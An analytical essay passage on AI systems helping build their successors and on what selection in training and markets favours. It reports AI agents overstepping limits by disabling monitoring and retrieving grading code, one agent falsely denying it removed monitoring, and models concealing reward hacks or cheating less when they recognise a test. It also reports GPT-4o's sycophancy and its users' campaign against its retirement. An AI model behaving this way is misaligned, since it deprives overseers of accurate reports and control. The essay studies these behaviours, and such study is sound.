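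The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private estimates differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it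 had observed in current ones.

AI development can speed up while people, rather than models, still make the decisions. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But if models improve twice as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as long to examine each step.

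### Who makes the six decisions

People set the training objective, and models now comment on it. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. Before publishing a new version in January 2026, the company asked several Claude models for feedback and made some changes in response. This counts as shaping, since people wrote the text and could ignore the feedback. Models also help choose research ideas. The essay on 虎嗅网 reports that Claude agents had proposed and tested their own hypotheses in about 800 hours of open-ended safety experiments, but that people chose the research questions and decided which findings would go into the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise states that people set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

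Anthropic's announcement of Claude's constitution describes Claude using the constitution to write training data for later versions of itself, including conversations in which the document is relevant and answers that fit its values. People set the purpose of this data, but the announcement doesn't specify how much of it they read or reject, so it is hard to tell whether Claude only influences the data or decides what most of it contains.

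Claude also ranks possible answers for use in training. This practice goes back to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A model reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and developers train a grader on many such choices. In the original work, people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and a model supplied those for harmlessness by applying principles that people had written.

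In its announcement, Anthropic does not say how many of these judgements people check. Its published figures for a related task, monitoring agents at work, give an idea of the scale. According to Reuters, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished work. IT之家 reports that this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 most urgent to people. Staff thus saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, chosen by software. That may be a sensible use of their time if the ranking is good, but to judge the ranking they would also need to read a random sample of the rest.

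AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest case of AI improving the computing systems used to train it. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models then make further changes to the best programs. One of the resulting programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google DeepMind reported that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Another made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

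Cutting training time by 1% saves Google a great deal of money, but halving it would take about 69 such cuts in a row. People wrote the measures AlphaEvolve used to judge its programs, and the method works only where a computer can score a proposal quickly and clearly. AlphaEvolve carried out decisions that people had specified. A scheduling rule determines how efficiently Google runs its jobs, but not which research projects should get the machines.

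Anthropic has published how it divides its computing power, but not how often a model's recommendation decides the split. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

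When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as instrumental in creating itself. Early versions helped to monitor and debug the training run, manage deployment and analyse test results. OpenAI's description is loose, because the versions that helped to debug the run were not the final version. According to the essay on 虎嗅网, OpenAI's staff controlled the model's objectives, basic design, computing power and final approval. But if an early version mistook a fault for noise, the staff deciding whether to approve the model might never learn of the fault. The most useful figure would be how often staff reject a version that a model recommends, but neither OpenAI's account of its research nor Anthropic's index gives it.

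OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Neither company describes a model ending or extending a major training run on its own authority. Models that monitor a run for faults, as early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did, still affect the decision, since people decide whether to stop a run partly from reports about it.

OpenAI expects models to take on more of this work. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. As in the other cases, people keep the formal decisions with such an intern, and models produce much of the information behind them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that models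 have had supporting roles in building their successors for years. That is true, but a person who relies on a model for the data, the test results and the summary of both has less independent basis for disagreeing with it than one who used a model only to write code.

### Asking models about their own training

Besides asking Claude to comment on drafts, Anthropic promises in the constitution to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, to develop ways for Claude to express disagreement, and to work with Claude on revising the norms it learns. In November 2025 the company also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they have about how it develops and uses later models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

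These practices let models give opinions but not make decisions. The opinions are also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned from the constitution will probably approve of much of it, just as the models in Hao and Ho's experiments answered according to the self-descriptions they had learned. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the constitution and does not treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right. Disagreement may be more informative, because training encouraged agreement. Comparing the answers of models that had and had not learned from the document would help to distinguish useful objections from answers that only repeat what a model was taught.

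The constitution also covers Claude's work training other models. Claude should shape them only as its instructions and the intentions behind them allow, not towards its own views of what training should aim for, and not to preserve its own traits. It should evaluate its copies and successors without special leniency, and keep its work understandable to people. These rules address the choice that Hao and Ho posed, in which some models made a successor a continuation of themselves instead of having it follow the operator. Experiments and audits would have to show whether Claude follows these instructions in long, unsupervised work.

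### Cases in which agents interfered with tests and monitoring

OpenAI has disclosed several cases from 2026 in which its agents altered the systems meant to test or watch them. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, November 2026). METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face that month during a cybersecurity test. It found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test awarded points, more than stealing the answers.

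The October cases arose in ordinary programming work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describe two of them. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed the monitoring from a program while moving the program to match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

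Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI also found several agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Neither news report explains how the company discovered these cases, which would help show whether its routine checks work or it was lucky. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not rate the cases among its most severe. It suggested that they might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues a task past the point where it should stop or ask. But it also said that it had no satisfying explanation yet and was still investigating whether the models had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

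### Over-persistence or an aim to control training?

The July case looks more like an attempt to control training, because evaluations help developers decide which version to keep. However, an agent that pursued only a high score on its current test would have just as much reason to look for the grading code. So would one of Mallen and Shlegeris's fitness-seekers, which pursue reward in general. To show an aim to control training, an agent would have to do something that affected its later weights or its successors but did not help with its current task, such as giving up points on a test to preserve some trait. OpenAI's account of the July case describes nothing like this.

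Over-persistence explains the October cases even better, since each change had a reason within the task. An agent told to match a reference version tends to remove whatever the reference lacks. Switching off a monitor also doesn't change an agent's own training, although it would make such a change easier to hide. The false denial is the hardest part to explain, because it didn't help finish the task. One denial isn't enough to show whether the agent was concealing the removal or made a mistake, like the invented tool calls in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

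Over-persistence and the pursuit of a score are the more likely explanations on this evidence, and neither requires a plan about future training. But the evidence comes only from cases that somebody noticed. An agent that deliberately and skilfully evaded monitoring would be less likely to appear in OpenAI's reports, so the reports are weak evidence that no such agent exists.

If an agent drops a monitor only because the reference version has none, people can see as little of its later work as if it had meant to hide something. The risk grows when agents work on the code that trains and tests their successors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself has warned that under full recursive self-improvement, occasional misalignment might build up, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people lost control. Removing monitors is one way that misalignment could become harder to understand.

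OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. One informative test would give agents the same job under two conditions, one where the monitor gets in the way of finishing and one where it doesn't. An agent that removes the monitor only because it is too persistent in trying to finish should leave it alone when it isn't in the way. If agents removed the monitor just as often in both conditions, excessive persistence would not explain their behaviour.

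## What selection has favoured in training runs and in the market

Ordinary training can also make a model harder to monitor, even if no agent tampers with the monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features that suggest a shortcut had become 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

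If the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking fast.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes the tests 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6, while a shortcut always passes and scores 1. With a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut, a model that takes it and says so scores 0.5, while a model that takes it silently still scores 1. Honest work now scores higher than the admitted shortcut but lower than the silent one, so training favours silence, much as selection favoured deception in Harris's model.

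In a comparable run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because rewarding a model for passing tests can increase shortcuts even without a penalty. Google did not use the penalised run for any production model.

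Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence but leaves some ugly reasoning in place. The policy may matter more for some models than others. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not exist yet.

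### Fewer shortcuts, or better recognition of tests

Developers have strong reasons to train models not to take shortcuts, and they seem to be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

A small experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. It cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third as often as the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice then took one task where it had cheated and added a sentence to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from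 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. On an ordinary programming benchmark, it exploited flaws that nobody had planted. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the added sentence was tried on only one task, so the experiment can't establish how much of the general improvement is real. But it does identify a problem with keeping the versions that do best on recognisable traps, which is that this favours trap recognition as well as honesty.

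Whether a model cheats may also depend more on the situation than on a fixed habit. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour changed with its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points. A low rate of cheating under a grader the model believes is competent is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under a weak one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. In a case like Google's, such measurements could help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of rewarding passed tests.

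### How users' approval entered GPT-4o's training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

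The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean an AI's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a new version given to a small share of users with the existing one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25. It changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

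The thumbs-up signal, the A/B test and the decision to release all rewarded answers that users liked. Checks that share a bias offer little more protection than one. The expert testers were OpenAI's most independent check, and the company overruled them because user feedback was positive. Real customers had an effect much like that of the simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times account that gives commercial pressure a larger role. Daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success, and a version of the update labelled "HH" won its A/B test because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. In its own account, OpenAI emphasises users' ratings more than return visits, but it says its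 A/B tests also measure usage patterns, so the two accounts are compatible.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Unlike a dog breeder, OpenAI could reverse the change in temperament for all its users, which took about 24 hours.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from that week. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

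Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and ran further checks on the categories most prone to error.

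Both collections come from a small number of people who chose to use the hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of nearly ten posts each. When OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had the previous April, that would be about half a million people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's appeal if OpenAI counted free users, since it had restored the model only for paying customers.

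OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Software developers can still reach some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that access ends in January 2027. The campaign to save the model has continued. In October 2026, a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI did so, users could keep a model they value, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.

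### Domestication with more than one breeder

The episode partly fits Boudry and Friederich's picture of domestication, because people designed the reward, chose which version to release, noticed the fault and removed it. OpenAI also responded as breeders are supposed to after a mistake, by promising to test for sycophancy before later releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

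Both the training reward and the A/B test favoured flattery, so it was not an accidental side effect of selection. It got through because the developers confused what users approved of with what was good for them. Users also took part in the selection, since their ratings trained the model, but probably few of them realised that clicking a thumbs-up button could affect how the chatbot behaved with everyone.

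The later campaign bears on Hendrycks's idea of a system that a company keeps because removing it would be a nuisance. GPT-4o became such a system. Users' attachment raised its fitness by keeping it in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement.

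Two facts weaken this reading. First, the flattering update lasted only a few days, and people campaigned to keep a different version of GPT-4o. Critics thought GPT-4o too agreeable in general, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes its successor's comparatively cold personality as part of the reason for the revolt. But a model can be warm without being sycophantic, and people who relied on GPT-4o for their work had sound reasons to object. Second, OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite the campaign. Three months earlier, Wu reports, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon had called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

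GPT-4o's warmth fared better than the model itself. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The users could influence later models without saving the old weights, and OpenAI could satisfy most of them without keeping the old model available. This was a case of domestication, although the domestication failed in April. It gives little support to the idea that a model can keep its place for long against a determined developer.

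### Family trees on Hugging Face

Thousands of developers make new versions of models with public weights, whereas OpenAI's models have one owner. The ancestry of these public models is partly on record. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They drew family trees connecting each fine-tuned model to the model it came from, then used the models' descriptions and other listed details to measure which traits passed down and which changed.

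Models in the same family resembled one another more than they resembled other models, as inheritance would predict. Some traits also drifted in a consistent direction from parent to offspring:

- Licences moved from restrictive, commercial terms towards permissive ones, or "copyleft" ones, which require people to share any modified version on the same terms.
- Models that worked in many languages gave rise to models described as English-only.
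- The documents describing the models became shorter, and more of their text came from templates or automatic tools.

The drift in licences is odd because people who modify a model released under restrictive terms usually aren't allowed to relax them. Carelessness may explain part of the drift, which could have happened without any change in the properties of the models.

The comparison with biology fails in one respect, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. This would be very surprising if mutations were rare and random. If a trait has two possible values and each fine-tuned model independently differs from its parent with probability *p*, then parent and offspring match with probability 1 − *p*, and two siblings match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Siblings match more often only if *p* is above 1/2. At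 *p* = 0.01, a parent and its offspring match 99% of the time and siblings 98%. At *p* = 0.8, the figures are 20% and 68%. For siblings to resemble each other more, changes have to be common and in the same direction, as they will be if most people who adapt a multilingual model want it to work in English.

This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that variation in AI is directed. It also means the drifts are weak evidence about selection, because in the Price equation a change between a parent and its offspring belongs to the transmission term. To find selection, one would have to test whether models with a given trait, such as a permissive licence, leave more descendants than models without it. Licences and documentation are also very different from the traits at issue in this debate. A study would be far more informative if it ran the models in one family through the same tests of honesty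 or obedience, then counted each one's descendants.

Inside a company, traits can pass from one model to the next through documents as well as weights. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for present models will carry over to later ones by default, although OpenAI says its specification is aimed at most three months ahead and Anthropic expects its constitution to change. If specified behaviour does carry over, a rule written for a chatbot could govern a system that runs for weeks on its own. Documents would pass traits on faithfully, and people could read them, which they can't do with weights.

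### What buyers reward

Buyers will probably reward reliability when they can see failures and are the ones harmed by them. Google released Gemini 4 at the end of September 2026 with impressive benchmark scores. The next day, Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, covered complaints that it did worse in real use, which Google disputed. Some customers evidently compare a model's scores with how well it works for them. But the complaints don't show that Google lost sales, and early impressions of a new model are often unreliable.

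The apparent fall in cheating supports the same conclusion. A company that buys a coding agent wants working software, and code that merely passes the tests will eventually fail when the company's customers use it. Developers who sell to such companies therefore have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, or at least the kinds that buyers discover.

Many ChatGPT users, by contrast, come for the conversation itself. Someone who gets an agreeable answer to a personal question may never find out that it was bad advice, because nothing visibly fails as it does when code crashes. The April update won approval in these conditions, and attachment was about twice as common as work dependence in the posts Lai studied. The same customers turned against the update once it was widely available and its flattery became hard to miss. People may reward a little flattery but object to a lot of it, which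 would give developers an incentive to supply an amount that draws no complaints.

OpenAI's usage figures are not enough to establish what people prefer. Nearly everyone had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 by January 2026, but GPT-5.2 was ChatGPT's default. A fair comparison would require offering both models without a default and asking users again some weeks later whether the advice had been any good.

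There is less evidence about autonomy, and the best of it comes from developers using their own models. Anthropic, a demanding customer, wanted more autonomy from Claude and used it as soon as it was available, so the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply. Such a customer also values persistence, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask questions saves little time. But OpenAI gives over-persistence as one explanation for why agents weakened its monitoring. A buyer who selects for agents that finish the job may also be selecting for agents that treat safeguards as obstacles, and won't notice as long as the job gets done.

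On this evidence, the market favours reliable systems when buyers can check the work, and otherwise favours systems that win their approval. Obedience to the developer's oversight is a separate trait, and there is little reason to expect sales to reward it, because few customers can observe it and most of the harm from its absence would fall on other people.

### Attempts to restrain the race

Competition pushes developers to delegate only if delegation gives them an advantage. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it does. Google's October report, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. If both are right, Google has a reason to copy Anthropic.

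Some of the people under this pressure have asked for help resisting it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatories had to prove where they worked, according to Wu, who found Roon's name among them. They asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself, and they addressed a government because no single company could provide those means. The letter is good evidence that many insiders feel constrained by the race, but it can't establish what share of them do, since people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

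Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation that would require the leading developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

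The wait would have little effect at first and a large one later. If a developer needs 180 days to build each much stronger model, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 270 days. If AI assistance then cuts the building time to 30 days, the cycle becomes 120 days, and the developer produces about three models a year instead of twelve. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Reviewers would have a fixed minimum of time with each model, which they would otherwise lose as development accelerates.

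The rule's effect depends heavily on how it defines "much stronger". If it applied to gains of 20% or more over the previous model, a developer could make five improvements of 10% each, end up with a model 61% stronger, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full review would prevent this, just as reviewers can limit drift by going back to the original specification. A national rule also wouldn't bind foreign rivals, so one that was three months behind could catch up during a single 90-day wait.

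David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for instance by asking for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The charge is somewhat convincing about compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, which a large company can more easily afford, although a law confined to the leading developers would spare most small ones. It is less convincing about the wait, which would most set back whichever company had the strongest models and used them most heavily in research. By METR's account, Anthropic may well be that company. But a company can ask for a rule it expects never to face, and it loses nothing by asking.

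The executives say they want a slower race, but they keep racing. This fits the version of Conitzer's model in which each party starts because the other will, though both would prefer that neither did. People who only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way. An agreement with compliance checks would help distinguish them from sincere executives, because a company that sincerely wanted a slower race would have reason to sign it.

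Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in a headline that it would criminalise today's AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

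Under a narrower ban, it would be hard to tell recursion from routine development. Every leading developer would already be breaking a law that covered any model that helps to build a better one. If the law covered only systems that rewrite their own training without human approval, a company whose committee approves every recommendation could comply without changing anything. A workable ban would have to specify which of the six decisions people must keep, and how a developer could show that its reviewers can refuse.
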